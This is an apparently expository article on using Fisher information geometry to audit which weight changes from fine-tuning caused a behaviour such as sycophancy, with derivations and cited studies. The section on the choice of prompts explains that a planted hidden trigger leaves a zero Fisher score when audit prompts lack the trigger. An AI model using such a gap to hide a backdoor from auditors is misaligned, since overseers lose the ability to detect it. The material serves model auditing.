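# Using Fisher information geometry to locate where fine-tuning changed a model

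## What does Fisher information measure in a fine-tuned model?

Fisher information, a quantity from statistics, measures how strongly a small change in a model's parameters alters the probabilities the model outputs. Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which changes its weights but not its architecture.

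Suppose an auditor has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and has noticed that the fine-tuned model praises users' bad arguments where the original criticised them. The auditor wants to know which weight changes caused this. Subtracting one set of weights from the other is easy, but the result is a list of billions of small differences that doesn't show which ones matter for flattery. The case is realistic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including this sort of flattery ("sycophancy").

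### The weight update

θ is the vector of all the base weights, and Δ is the weight update, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. The form of Δ depends on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computation and memory in a large model (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Where to Adapt Matters*). LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular method that needs less of both. It freezes the original weight matrices and learns an addition to each adapted matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices.

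For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains only 65,536, split between a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix. This simplifies the auditor's job only somewhat, because the product of the two matrices generally has few or no zeros. Δ therefore still has millions of nonzero entries in every adapted matrix, though they can form far fewer patterns than full fine-tuning allows.

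Model diffing compares a model before and after training to find what changed inside it. Much of this work compares activations, the intermediate values a model computes between input and output. Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a long list of candidate features, and then look for features that are active in the fine-tuned model and missing from the base model. Barez and colleagues warn that this can produce false positives. The direction that represents a feature can rotate during fine-tuning, and current methods of this type cannot distinguish a rotated old feature from a new one, so a feature that seems exclusive to one model needs further checking.

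Fisher-based methods start from the weights and the output probabilities, so they work without a list of features. They require a measure of how much a given weight change matters.

### The Fisher matrix and the KL divergence

Let p(y | x, θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the next token y after the text x. The gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to θ, written g, is a vector with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of y changes as that weight increases. If an entry is large, whether positive or negative, a small change to that weight makes y noticeably more or less likely.

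The Fisher matrix F is the average of the outer product ggᵀ, with y drawn from the model's own probabilities and x from some set of inputs:

F = E[ g gᵀ ]

The outer product is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ. The diagonal of F therefore holds each weight's average squared gradient. Each off-diagonal entry corresponds to a pair of weights and is large when the two tend to affect the same log-probabilities. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table has 49 quintillion entries, which is too many to store, so most practical methods in this field use a smaller approximation.

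The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Between the base model and the fine-tuned model, for one input x, it is

KL = Σ p(y | x, θ) · [ log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x, θ + Δ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. In words: draw outputs from the base model and average how much log-probability each one loses under the fine-tuned model. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

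### Why nearby models differ by about ½ΔᵀFΔ

The link between the two quantities is a Taylor expansion, and it is short enough to do in full. When Δ is small, the log-probability under the fine-tuned weights is approximately

log p(y | x, θ + Δ) ≈ log p(y | x, θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(y | x, θ). Put this into the formula for the KL divergence and take the terms in turn.

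The zeroth-order term is log p(y | x, θ) minus itself, which is zero.

The first-order term is minus the average of gᵀΔ over outputs y drawn from the base model. Since g is the gradient of log p, it equals ∇p / p. Multiplying g by p and summing over y therefore gives the sum of ∇p, which is the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is 1 for any model weights, so its gradient is zero and the first-order term is zero too.

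The second-order term is −½Δᵀ E[H] Δ. Differentiating ∇p / p once more gives H = ∇²p / p − ggᵀ. The average of the first piece is zero for the same reason as before: it is the second derivative of a total that always equals 1. What remains is E[H] = −E[ggᵀ] = −F. Hence

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

with an error of third order in Δ. The quantity on the right is the Fisher score of the update. Nothing here depends on which model comes first in the KL divergence. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that the second-order term is the same in both directions, although the KL divergence itself is not symmetric.

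The score ΔᵀFΔ is never negative, because F is an average of outer products. Doubling the update quadruples the score. An update scores zero if its effects on every output cancel to first order, no matter how many weights it changes. The score is a single number for the whole update, so dividing it among parameters requires further choices.

The same expansion looks simpler one step before the output. A language model first computes a logit for each token, an unrestricted real number, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) carries out the expansion in the logits, for a fine-tuned model against its reference model, and arrives at the second-derivative matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of token probabilities.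 To get back to the weights one needs only J, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives the result:

F = E[ Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J ]

The formula contains no labels, so an auditor can estimate F from prompts alone. The product JΔ lists the first-order logit changes that the update causes. The score ½ΔᵀFΔ is half the variance of those changes across tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities and averaged over inputs. If the update raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities don't change. An auditor who wants only the total score can compute JΔ with one linearised forward pass per input, without forming the very large matrix F.

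### A model with one weight

The smallest example has a single weight θ and two possible outputs, yes and no. Let θ be the logit of yes, so that the probability of yes is p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p when the output is yes and −p when it is no. Yes comes up with probability p, so the average squared derivative is

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Suppose fine-tuning raises θ by 0.2. If the base model's probability of yes is p = 0.5, then F = 0.25 and the score is ½ × 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.005 nats, close to the exact KL divergence of 0.00499. The probability of yes rises from 50% to about 55%. If the base model starts at p = 0.99, then F = 0.0099 and the same weight change scores about 0.0002 nats, with the probability rising from 99% to about 99.2%. The first change has about 25 times the effect of the second, but ranking weight changes by size would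 rate them equal.

At p = 0.99 the quadratic approximation is slightly off. The exact divergence is 0.000186 nats for a change of +0.2 and 0.000212 nats for a change of −0.2, while the quadratic formula gives 0.000198 for both. The error is harmless at this scale, but it grows with the step size and can ruin the estimate for large updates.

Something similar happens in real language models. *MixSD* (2026), a study of how to teach a model new facts without damaging it, compares ways of training Qwen3 models on invented facts. Standard fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model raised recall of the facts to 100% but cut its average score on five general benchmarks from 72.2 to 46.1. When the training text came largely from the model's own distribution, recall reached 97% and the average was 72.4. Across such runs, the length of Δ poorly predicted how much a model had forgotten, while a Fisher-weighted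 length correlated with forgetting far more strongly. This is good evidence that the weighting captures something raw size misses. However, the correlation is between whole updates, so it does not show which weights within an update caused the forgetting.

Pang and colleagues measured a Fisher-type sensitivity, averaged over each layer's weights, in Llama models fine-tuned on mathematics or code. It was highest in the early layers, fell with depth and rose again near the end. They then added LoRA only to certain layers, which they chose using the similarity between a layer's input and its output. This proxy takes less compute than the Fisher scores and had a strong negative correlation with them (rank correlations of −0.76 to −0.91). With Llama-3.2-3B and mathematics, ordinary LoRA in every layer lowered the commonsense average from 59.1 to 43.8, while the selective version kept it at 58.1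 and did slightly better at mathematics (66.9 against 65.8). The experiment shows that it matters where an update goes, but it supports Fisher information as a guide only indirectly, because the layers were chosen using the proxy.

### From Fisher to Amari

Ronald Fisher developed the idea in the 1920s, building on some results of Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, to describe how much information an observation carries about an unknown parameter. If a small change in the parameter changes the probabilities a lot, a few observations are enough to estimate it accurately. In 1945 C. R. Rao treated Fisher's matrix as a metric, a rule for measuring lengths in a space whose points are probability distributions. Nikolai Chentsov later proved that, up to a constant factor, it is the only such metric that stays the same when the data are replaced by a summary that keeps everything relevant to the parameter.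 Shun'ichi Amari built much of the modern theory, known as information geometry, and brought it into machine learning with the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of F. Martens shows that this gives the direction of steepest descent when distance is measured by KL divergence instead of by the length of the weight change. The KL divergence depends only on the distributions, so rescaling a weight by ten and compensating elsewhere in the network changes the length of Δ but not ½ΔᵀFΔ.

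### The Hessian of the loss and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Much of the literature on neural networks uses a different matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian of the loss. The loss is the average of −log p(y | x, θ) over a dataset, where y is the dataset's label. Authors sometimes treat the Hessian and F as the same matrix. As Martens explains, both are averages of the second derivatives of −log p, but the Hessian uses the dataset's labels as outputs, while F uses outputs drawn from the model. The two therefore agree when the labels occur as often as the model predicts, and *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes F as approaching the Hessian as the model's distribution approaches the true one.

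The Gauss-Newton matrix also connects them. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the (generalised) Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the average of JᵀAJ, where A holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The second comes from the curvature of the network, meaning the second derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, with each logit's curvature weighted by the model's error on that logit.

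For a softmax output with cross-entropy loss, A is diag(p) − ppᵀ whatever the label is, so the Gauss-Newton matrix equals F on the same inputs (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*). The Hessian equals both when its second part is zero, which happens if the model fits every label perfectly or if the logits are linear in the weights. In other cases, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the difference between the Hessian and F by a quantity that shrinks as the model's errors shrink.

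In the yes/no model, with θ itself as the logit, the Hessian is p(1 − p) for either label, the same as F. If the logit is instead θ², then at θ = 1, p is about 0.73 and F is p(1 − p) × (2θ)², or 0.79. The Hessian is now 0.25 if the label is yes and 2.25 if the label is no. The average of those two values, weighted by the model's own probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, is 0.79, the same as F.

F is the better choice for comparing two models because it is the exact Hessian of the KL divergence between them at the base model. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) makes this argument for small changes to a model's input, and the same argument applies to small changes in the weights. In the second derivative of the KL divergence, the network's own curvature is multiplied by the gap between the two distributions, which is zero at Δ = 0. The loss is less convenient for this comparison because a base model is rarely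 at a minimum of the loss on the auditor's data, so the loss has a slope as well as a curvature, and a large change in the outputs can leave the loss unchanged.

### The choice of inputs and outputs

The Fisher matrix F is an average over inputs, so it depends on the inputs chosen as well as on the model. In theory, the inputs come from the distribution of texts the model will process. Nobody can specify that distribution, so in practice researchers use a finite set of examples.

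The choice of prompts can determine the Fisher score. Suppose we extend the yes/no model so that its logit is b + wx, where x is 1 if the prompt contains a certain phrase and 0 otherwise. The Fisher entry for the weight w is the average of p(1 − p)x² over the prompts. If fine-tuning raised w by 0.2 and p = 0.5 throughout, the score is again 0.005 nats when every prompt contains the phrase. It falls to 0.00005 when one prompt in a hundred contains it. When no prompt does, the score is exactly zero, and it would still be zero if fine-tuning had raised w by 20. A developer who planted a hidden trigger in a model could leave this kind of change, and an auditor whose prompts lacked the trigger would get a score of zero for a weight that had moved a long way.

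By definition, the outputs used to compute F come from the model, but many implementations use the dataset's labels instead, because training already computes those gradients. This gives the empirical Fisher, which Pang and colleagues computed and which can be very different from F. In the one-weight model at p = 0.99, F is 0.0099. The empirical Fisher is (1 − p)² = 0.0001 if the label is yes, about a hundred times too small, and about 0.98 if the label is no, about a hundred times too large. Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher goes to zero on examples that a model fits perfectly, while F in general does not. They add that using the labels saves little computation, since sampling one output from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of F for the same amount of work. Statisticians, however, often use "empirical Fisher" for a matrix with sampled inputs and the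 model's own outputs, which machine-learning authors call simply the Fisher.

For the auditor with the flattering model, the sensible inputs are prompts in which users make bad arguments, with outputs sampled from the base model. A high score on these prompts means that the update changed what the model says in response, but the change may not be the one the auditor is looking for. KL divergence counts all shifts in probability alike, so a new habit of opening with "Certainly" can add as many nats as a new willingness to agree.

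## How can a change be divided among parameters and directions?

Written out in full, the Fisher score of an update is a sum over pairs of weights:

½ΔᵀFΔ = ½ Σᵢ FᵢᵢΔᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

Each term in the first sum belongs to one weight, while each term in the second, called a cross term, belongs to two. Calculating how much each weight contributed therefore requires a rule for assigning the cross terms.

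### Single parameters

The usual choice is to drop the cross terms. This amounts to using the diagonal Fisher, as elastic weight consolidation does, and it gives each weight a share of ½FᵢᵢΔᵢ². A model with only two weights is enough to show what can go wrong. Let

F = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The 0.9 means that the two weights affect the output probabilities in nearly the same way, so raising one while lowering the other almost cancels out. For the update Δ = (1, −1), the true score is ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1. The diagonal Fisher gives ½(1 + 1) = 1.0, which is ten times too high. For Δ = (1, 1), the true score is ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9, and the diagonal Fisher again gives 1.0, about half the right answer. (These updates are large to keep the arithmetic simple. Dividing them by 10 divides every score by 100 and changes none of the comparisons.)

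If the sign of each Δᵢ were chosen independently at random, the cross terms would average to zero and the diagonal score would be correct on average. This is why 1.0 is the average of 0.1 and 1.9. But training moves weights together to achieve some effect, so there is no reason to expect their signs to be random. In a model with n weights, the true score can be anything from zero to n times the diagonal score.

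Another option is to keep the cross terms and give half of each to either weight. Weight i then gets ½Δᵢ(FΔ)ᵢ, where (FΔ)ᵢ is the i-th entry of the vector FΔ. These shares add up to the exact total, but some of them can be negative. With the same F and Δ = (1, −0.5), the true score is 0.175, and three reasonable ways of counting disagree about where it comes from:

| Way of counting | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Sum |
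|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the cross terms | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Halve the cross terms | 0.275 | −0.1 | 0.175 |
| Restore one weight and record the fall in the score | 0.05 | −0.325 | −0.275 |

The change in weight 2 offsets part of the change in weight 1, so restoring weight 2 to its base value would raise the score from 0.175 to 0.5. Only the bottom row matches an intervention test, in which the auditor restores some weights and looks at the result, but its entries don't add up to the total. The diagonal shares are the easiest to compute, but they don't show this offset.

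### Layers

Grouping the weights by layer keeps the cross terms between weights in the same layer but drops those between layers. The score of layer ℓ is ½Δ_ℓᵀF_ℓΔ_ℓ, where Δ_ℓ is the part of the update in that layer and F_ℓ is the corresponding block of the Fisher matrix. If the two weights in the example are in the same layer, the layer score is exact. If they are in different layers, the layer scores add up to 1.0 for both updates, and the error is as large as before.

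The layer split has a much smaller worst-case error than the single-parameter split. For a model with 32 layers, the true score is at most 32 times the sum of the layer scores, while for single weights the factor is in the billions. The auditor can also measure the layer split's error by subtracting the sum of the layer scores from the total score, which gives the total contribution of the cross-layer terms. One linearised forward pass per input gives the total score, and repeating the pass with Δ set to zero outside one layer gives that layer's score.

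Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, apply the layer split to the individual steps of a training run. They bound the distance from the pretrained model by adding up the Fisher-weighted size of every step and multiplying by the number of steps. The multiplication accounts for cross terms, which steps have too. If a weight rises by 1 early in training and falls by 1 later, both steps add to the sum, but the final update for that weight is zero. The sum therefore depends on the route that training took, which an auditor cannot reconstruct from only the weights before and after.

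Their method tracks how the distribution of Fisher values in each group of weights shifts during training, and it freezes the groups whose distributions have stabilized. When they fine-tuned SAM2-Tiny, an image-segmentation model, to detect cracks, the average shift was 11 times larger in the most active layers than in the nearly stationary ones. This is evidence that layers adapt unevenly, but the method measures changes in F and does not calculate or rank each layer's contribution to ½ΔᵀFΔ.

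### Eigenvectors

There is a way to get rid of the cross terms completely. F is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors uₖ, which are directions that F stretches by a factor λₖ (the eigenvalue) without turning them. If the update is Δ = Σ cₖuₖ, with each uₖ of length 1, then

½ΔᵀFΔ = ½ Σₖ λₖcₖ²

Every term is zero or positive, and the terms add up exactly to the total score. In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1.9, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.1. The update (1, −1) lies entirely along the second eigenvector with coefficient √2, which gives the correct score of ½ × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. The update (1, 1) lies entirely along the first, also with coefficient √2, which gives the correct score of ½ × 1.9 × 2 = 1.9.

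However, an eigenvector doesn't correspond to a place in the network, because it can mix weights from every layer. The interactions that appeared as cross terms are now part of the eigenvectors themselves. An auditor might learn that one eigenvector accounts for 30% of the score and still not know what it does. Computing the eigenvectors of the full matrix is also infeasible for a large model, which is one reason to use K-FAC's approximate eigenvectors for one layer at a time.

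Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) base their theory of safety damage on this split in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They define a separate Fisher matrix for each skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by averaging over prompts that exercise the skill. They project the weight update onto the subspace spanned by that matrix's leading eigenvectors, the "alignment sensitivity subspace". An update with a large component in this subspace must have a high score on those prompts.

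How many eigenvectors to include is a judgement call. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured the eigenvalues of a smaller matrix related to F that describes how next-token probabilities respond to changes in the model's final hidden state. In models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank between the 2nd and the 80th. The 80th was about a fortieth of the 2nd, and there was no obvious cutoff between them. If the Fisher matrix over the weights behaves similarly, the share of an update that falls in "the sensitive subspace" will depend a good deal on how many eigenvectors the researcher includes.

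### What survives a change of coordinates

The same model can have many different lists of weights, much as the same point on a map can have different coordinates. Let C be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones. The Fisher matrices are then related by F_old = CᵀF_new C, a rule that *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) includes in its summary of the geometry. A small update becomes Δ_new = CΔ_old. Putting the two together,

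Δ_oldᵀ F_old Δ_old = Δ_oldᵀ Cᵀ F_new C Δ_old = Δ_newᵀ F_new Δ_new

so the total score is the same in both descriptions. The shares are another matter.

Suppose we measure the second weight in the example in units a tenth as large. A change of 1 becomes a change of 10, and F₂₂ falls from 1 to 0.01, so the product F₂₂Δ₂² is still 1. The choice of units can therefore change a ranking of weights by Fᵢᵢ alone, but not a ranking by FᵢᵢΔᵢ².

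Rotating the coordinates changes the diagonal shares, even though the model and the update stay the same. If the two eigenvectors of F become the new axes, the update (1, −1) becomes (0, √2), and the diagonal entries of F become 1.9 and 0.1. The diagonal shares then go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 0.1.

The eigenvector split has the opposite weakness. Rotating the coordinates rotates the eigenvectors too, so every share stays the same, but changing the units produces different eigenvectors. After the tenfold rescaling of the second weight, the leading eigenvector points almost entirely along the first weight. The update (1, 1), which lay along a single eigenvector before the rescaling, now splits into shares of about 1.81 and 0.09.

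| Split | Cross terms | After rescaling single weights | After rotating within a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parameter, diagonal Fisher | Omits all of them | Same shares | Different shares |
| Layer | Keeps those within a layer, omits the rest | Same shares | Same shares |
| Eigenvector of F | None remain | Different shares | Same shares |

Of the three, only the layer split is unaffected by both kinds of change, as long as the new coordinates don't mix weights from different layers.

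Real networks allow such changes. One can reorder the attention heads in a transformer layer, or rotate the vectors inside a head and undo the rotation in the next matrix, without changing the model's outputs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, tested how this affects which weights an update changes. They first compared five models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of weights changed in both divided by the number changed in either. In the block they examined, the overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. They then rotated or reordered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without altering its function, and trained it again. The overlap with an ordinary run dropped to the chance level in those two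 layers and stayed high in all the others.

Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the pretrained model's geometry steers the update. For an auditor, it also implies that a list of changed weights means little without the basis used to express them. Which parameter is responsible for a change depends only partly on the basis, because the nonlinear functions in a transformer's feed-forward layers act on individual neurons, so rotating the neurons into one another would change what the model computes. Claims about a neuron in these layers are therefore better justified than claims about a single coordinate inside an attention head.

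A weight with a zero in Δ may still have received updates during training that were too small to be stored. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They attribute the sparsity to the 16-bit number format, which rounded many small changes away.

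### Adding a behaviour

All the scores so far are unsigned, and none identifies which behaviour changed. Because Δ and −Δ score the same, ½ΔᵀFΔ has the same value for an update that makes a model more flattering and for the reverse update, which makes it less so.

To bring in the behaviour, the auditor needs a measure b of it. For the flattering model, b could be the log-probability of praise minus the log-probability of criticism, averaged over prompts with bad arguments. Let g now stand for the gradient of b at the base weights (instead of the gradient of one log-probability). To first order, the update changes b by

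gᵀΔ = Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ

This number has a sign, and it divides among weights or layers with no cross terms. The shares still depend on the basis, and large shares can cancel each other. But gᵀΔ alone doesn't show how the change in b compares with the update's other effects on the model. If an update raises b by 1, that could be its main effect or a side effect of a much bigger change.

The comparison uses the natural gradient, n = F⁺g, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F. The pseudoinverse inverts F along every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and gives zero along the others. F may not have an ordinary inverse, because a neural network usually has parameter directions that leave every output unchanged to first order, and F is zero along them.

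The derivation requires g to lie in the range of F, meaning that g has no component along those zero directions. This holds whenever b is a smooth function of the model's output probabilities on the prompts used for F. If Fv = 0, moving along v changes none of those probabilities to first order, so it cannot change b to first order either. The requirement can fail if the auditor measures b on other prompts, such as ones with a hidden trigger, because a direction with Fv = 0 may then change b. Including the prompts for b among the prompts for F fixes this.

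With g in the range of F, FF⁺g = g, and so

nᵀFΔ = gᵀF⁺FΔ = gᵀΔ

In words, the first-order change in b is the inner product of the natural gradient and the update, with F as the measure of lengths and angles. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for this inner product says that, for any update δ,

(gᵀδ)² ≤ (nᵀFn)(δᵀFδ) = (gᵀF⁺g)(δᵀFδ)

Any update that changes b by the same amount as Δ therefore has a Fisher score of at least ½(gᵀΔ)² / (gᵀF⁺g). The cheapest such update is a multiple of n. Dividing this minimum by the score of the actual update gives the alignment ratio:

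(gᵀΔ)² / (gᵀF⁺g · ΔᵀFΔ)

This is the smallest KL divergence that could produce that first-order change in b, divided by the KL divergence that the update produced, both computed with the quadratic approximation. It lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the shares of individual weights, it doesn't depend on the coordinate system, because gᵀΔ, gᵀF⁺g and ΔᵀFΔ are the same in every coordinate system.

### A small case

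In the earlier example, F = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. If b depends only on the first weight, with g = (1, 0), then n is about (5.26, −4.74) and gᵀF⁺g is about 5.26. Raising b by 1 therefore takes at least 1/(2 × 5.26) = 0.095 nats. The update that achieves this minimum is (1, −0.9), which also lowers the second weight. Lowering the second weight has no effect on b, but it cancels most of the side effects of raising the first.

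| Update | First-order change in b | Fisher score | Alignment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 0.05 |

All three updates have the same effect on b. Nearly all of the KL divergence from (1, −1) was necessary for that effect, while 95% of the KL divergence from (1, 1) was not. The update (1, 1) is the sum of (1, −0.9), which scores 0.095 and produces the whole effect on b, and (0, 1.9), which scores 1.805 and leaves b unchanged. The two scores add up to 1.9 because the natural gradient is perpendicular to the remainder when angles are measured with F. This gives a fourth way to split an update, into a part that changes the behaviour and a part that changes everything else, with no cross term between them.

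A high alignment ratio does not show that training targeted b. For the update (1, −1), a second behaviour that depends only on the second weight falls by 1 and also has a ratio of 0.95. The two ratios add up to more than 1 because the smallest update, measured by Fisher length, that raises one behaviour points in nearly the same direction as the smallest update that lowers the other. An auditor who tested only b could therefore conclude that it was the target when training had targeted the second behaviour.

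A low ratio does not necessarily mean the behaviour was incidental, because in a large model it can still be far above chance. If the update pointed in a random direction (random with respect to the Fisher metric), the ratio would average 1 divided by the rank of F. With a rank of 10,000, that average is 0.0001, so a ratio of 0.01 is a hundred times what chance would give.

### Evidence from models

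Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome (2026), in *The cost of useful natural gradient updates*, measure how good a direction is by the square root of this ratio, which they call the Fisher cosine. It equals the improvement along that direction divided by the best improvement available for the same KL divergence. *CurES* (2025), a method for choosing training prompts, relies on the same limit and gives the best first-order improvement within a KL radius of δ as √(2δ · gᵀF⁻¹g).

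In one test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a logistic model has two weights, a Fisher matrix proportional to [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and an objective that depends only on the first weight. For the ordinary gradient, the formula gives a Fisher cosine of √0.75, or about 87%, and the measured improvement was 88.3% of the best possible. They also estimated the natural gradient from samples. At one sample size, only 31.9% of the estimates were close to the true direction by ordinary distance, but the average Fisher cosine across all the estimates was 99.5%, as was the average improvement. Judging the estimates by ordinary distance would therefore have meant rejecting directions that worked almost perfectly. However, this is a toy model whose Fisher matrix is known exactly.

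No published study seems to have compared a language model's finished fine-tuning update with a natural gradient, whether by the alignment ratio or any other measure. One obstacle is the computation required, which *CurES* notes is why researchers often avoid natural gradients. Zhu and colleagues, whose theory bounds √(ΔᵀFΔ), thought curvature would take too much computation to measure in reasoning models, so they used large entries of a low-rank approximation to the weights instead.

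Solving Fn = g does not require storing F, because the conjugate gradient method needs only products of F with a vector. Picozzi gives a worst-case limit of 85 iterations for a model of any width, provided that a damping term equal to 1% of the largest eigenvalue is added first. However, damping distorts the answer along directions whose eigenvalues are smaller than the damping, and it makes the result depend on the coordinates again. In Picozzi's tests, the damped direction stayed the same under a change of coordinates only when the damping term changed with them.

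Picozzi's experiments come closest to the missing analysis, though most of them concern activations. In one, he made 303 removals of individual sparse-autoencoder features from Pythia-410M and ranked them by (gᵀΔ)²/ΔᵀFΔ, using activation changes in place of weight changes. This is the alignment ratio without the factor gᵀF⁺g. The ranking had a correlation of 0.935 with the fraction of the probability change that fell on the chosen token, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching, a standard gradient-based estimate of a component's effect. Attribution patching was better at predicting the size of the effect, which makes sense because the ratio measures how selective a change is, and a tiny change can be very selective.

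Picozzi also trained LoRA updates by natural gradient. In Pythia-410M, these updates caused 60 to 250 times less unwanted change than updates from Adam, the standard optimiser, for the same change in the target. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can cause far more unwanted change than necessary, and that its alignment ratios may be low even when the target behaviour is exactly what the developer trained for. The advantage depends heavily on the comparison. It was only 1.57-fold in a 70-million-parameter model when compared with a tuned optimiser that had an explicit penalty on KL divergence.

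A penalty of this kind also changes the efficiency of larger models. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on mathematics reached the same reward at a lower KL divergence when KL regularisation was stronger. Comparing reward with KL divergence needs no Fisher matrix, but it only ranks training runs against one another and doesn't show how far the best run is from the minimum.

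*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) already uses the name "Fisher alignment" for a different quantity, the similarity between the Fisher matrices of two tasks, which helps predict whether training on one task will help with the other. This similarity doesn't involve a weight update or a measure of behaviour, so a high value is not evidence that a particular update produced a particular behaviour efficiently.

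## When does the quadratic approximation mislead?

The Fisher score ½ΔᵀFΔ is a good estimate of the KL divergence if the update is small, the prompts bring out the behaviour in question, and the auditor has enough gradients to estimate F. Ordinary fine-tuning can break any of these conditions, and the auditor can't tell from the score alone when it has.

### Large steps

In the yes/no model, let the base probability of yes be 0.99, which corresponds to a logit of about 4.6, and suppose fine-tuning lowers the logit by 6. The probability of yes falls to about 0.20. The Fisher score is ½ × 6² × 0.0099 = 0.18 nats, but the true KL divergence is

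0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.197) + 0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.803) = 1.55 nats

which is nearly nine times as much. At p = 0.99 the curvature p(1 − p) is tiny, because a small change in the logit barely moves a probability that is already close to 1. As the logit falls, the curvature rises, and at p = 0.5 it is 25 times its starting value. The update passes through that region, but the formula uses the starting value the whole way.

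The quadratic approximation also gives 0.18 nats for raising the logit by 6, but the true divergence is only 0.05. So an update that overturns a confident answer gets the same score as one that makes it slightly more confident, even though their true divergences differ by a factor of about 30. This is a problem for safety audits because a model that reliably refuses harmful requests has very confident outputs on the prompts the audit most needs to check.

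Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, attribute the poor record of elastic weight consolidation to this effect. The method uses the diagonal Fisher to decide which weights to protect, but once a network classifies its training data correctly and confidently, its Fisher entries nearly vanish, even for the weights that produce the correct answers. The empirical Fisher, which they use, shrinks even faster. They therefore flip the sign of every logit before computing the entries. If the correct label is yes and the model gives it a probability of 0.99, this raises the entry from 0.0001 to 0.98. The change may well protect the right weights, but the result no longer approximates a KL divergence.

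The quadratic can also overestimate the divergence. If the base probability is 0.5 and the logit moves by 6, the quadratic score is 4.5 nats and the true divergence is 2.3. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study vectors added to a model's last hidden state. They note that neither the score nor the divergence is an upper bound on the other. Both are at most half the squared length of the change in the logits, but for a change of 6 that limit is 18 nats, far too loose to be useful.

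### The base model, the fine-tuned model or the path between them

An obvious response is to compute F somewhere else. For the drop of 6, the choices give very different answers:

| Where F is evaluated | Estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2.85 |
| Plain average along the straight line between them | 2.38 |
| Average along the line, weighted towards the base model | 1.55 |

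The last row is exact. If s runs from 0 at the base model to 1 at the fine-tuned model, then

KL = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) ΔᵀF(θ + sΔ)Δ ds

The weights 1 − s integrate to ½, so the formula reduces to the ordinary score when F is constant. Replacing 1 − s with s gives the KL divergence in the other direction, which is 3.20 nats here. This version also follows from Entesari and colleagues' result that the gradient of the per-token divergence at a steering vector u is exactly F(u)u. The unweighted average of F gives the mean of the two divergences.

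These formulas are exact when the logits change linearly along the line. In a deep network, the logits generally don't change linearly, and the network's curvature adds another term.

Adding up scores along the actual training path can give too low a total. Suppose training covers the drop of 6 in 600 equal steps. The 600 scores add up to only 0.004 nats, because a sum of squares leaves out the cross terms between steps. Multiplying this sum by the number of steps, as Rostami and colleagues do in their bound, brings the total back to 2.38. In their four runs with a small vision model, the average cosine similarity between consecutive updates was 0.87 to 0.89, so the steps mostly reinforced each other and the sum without that multiplication would have been too low.

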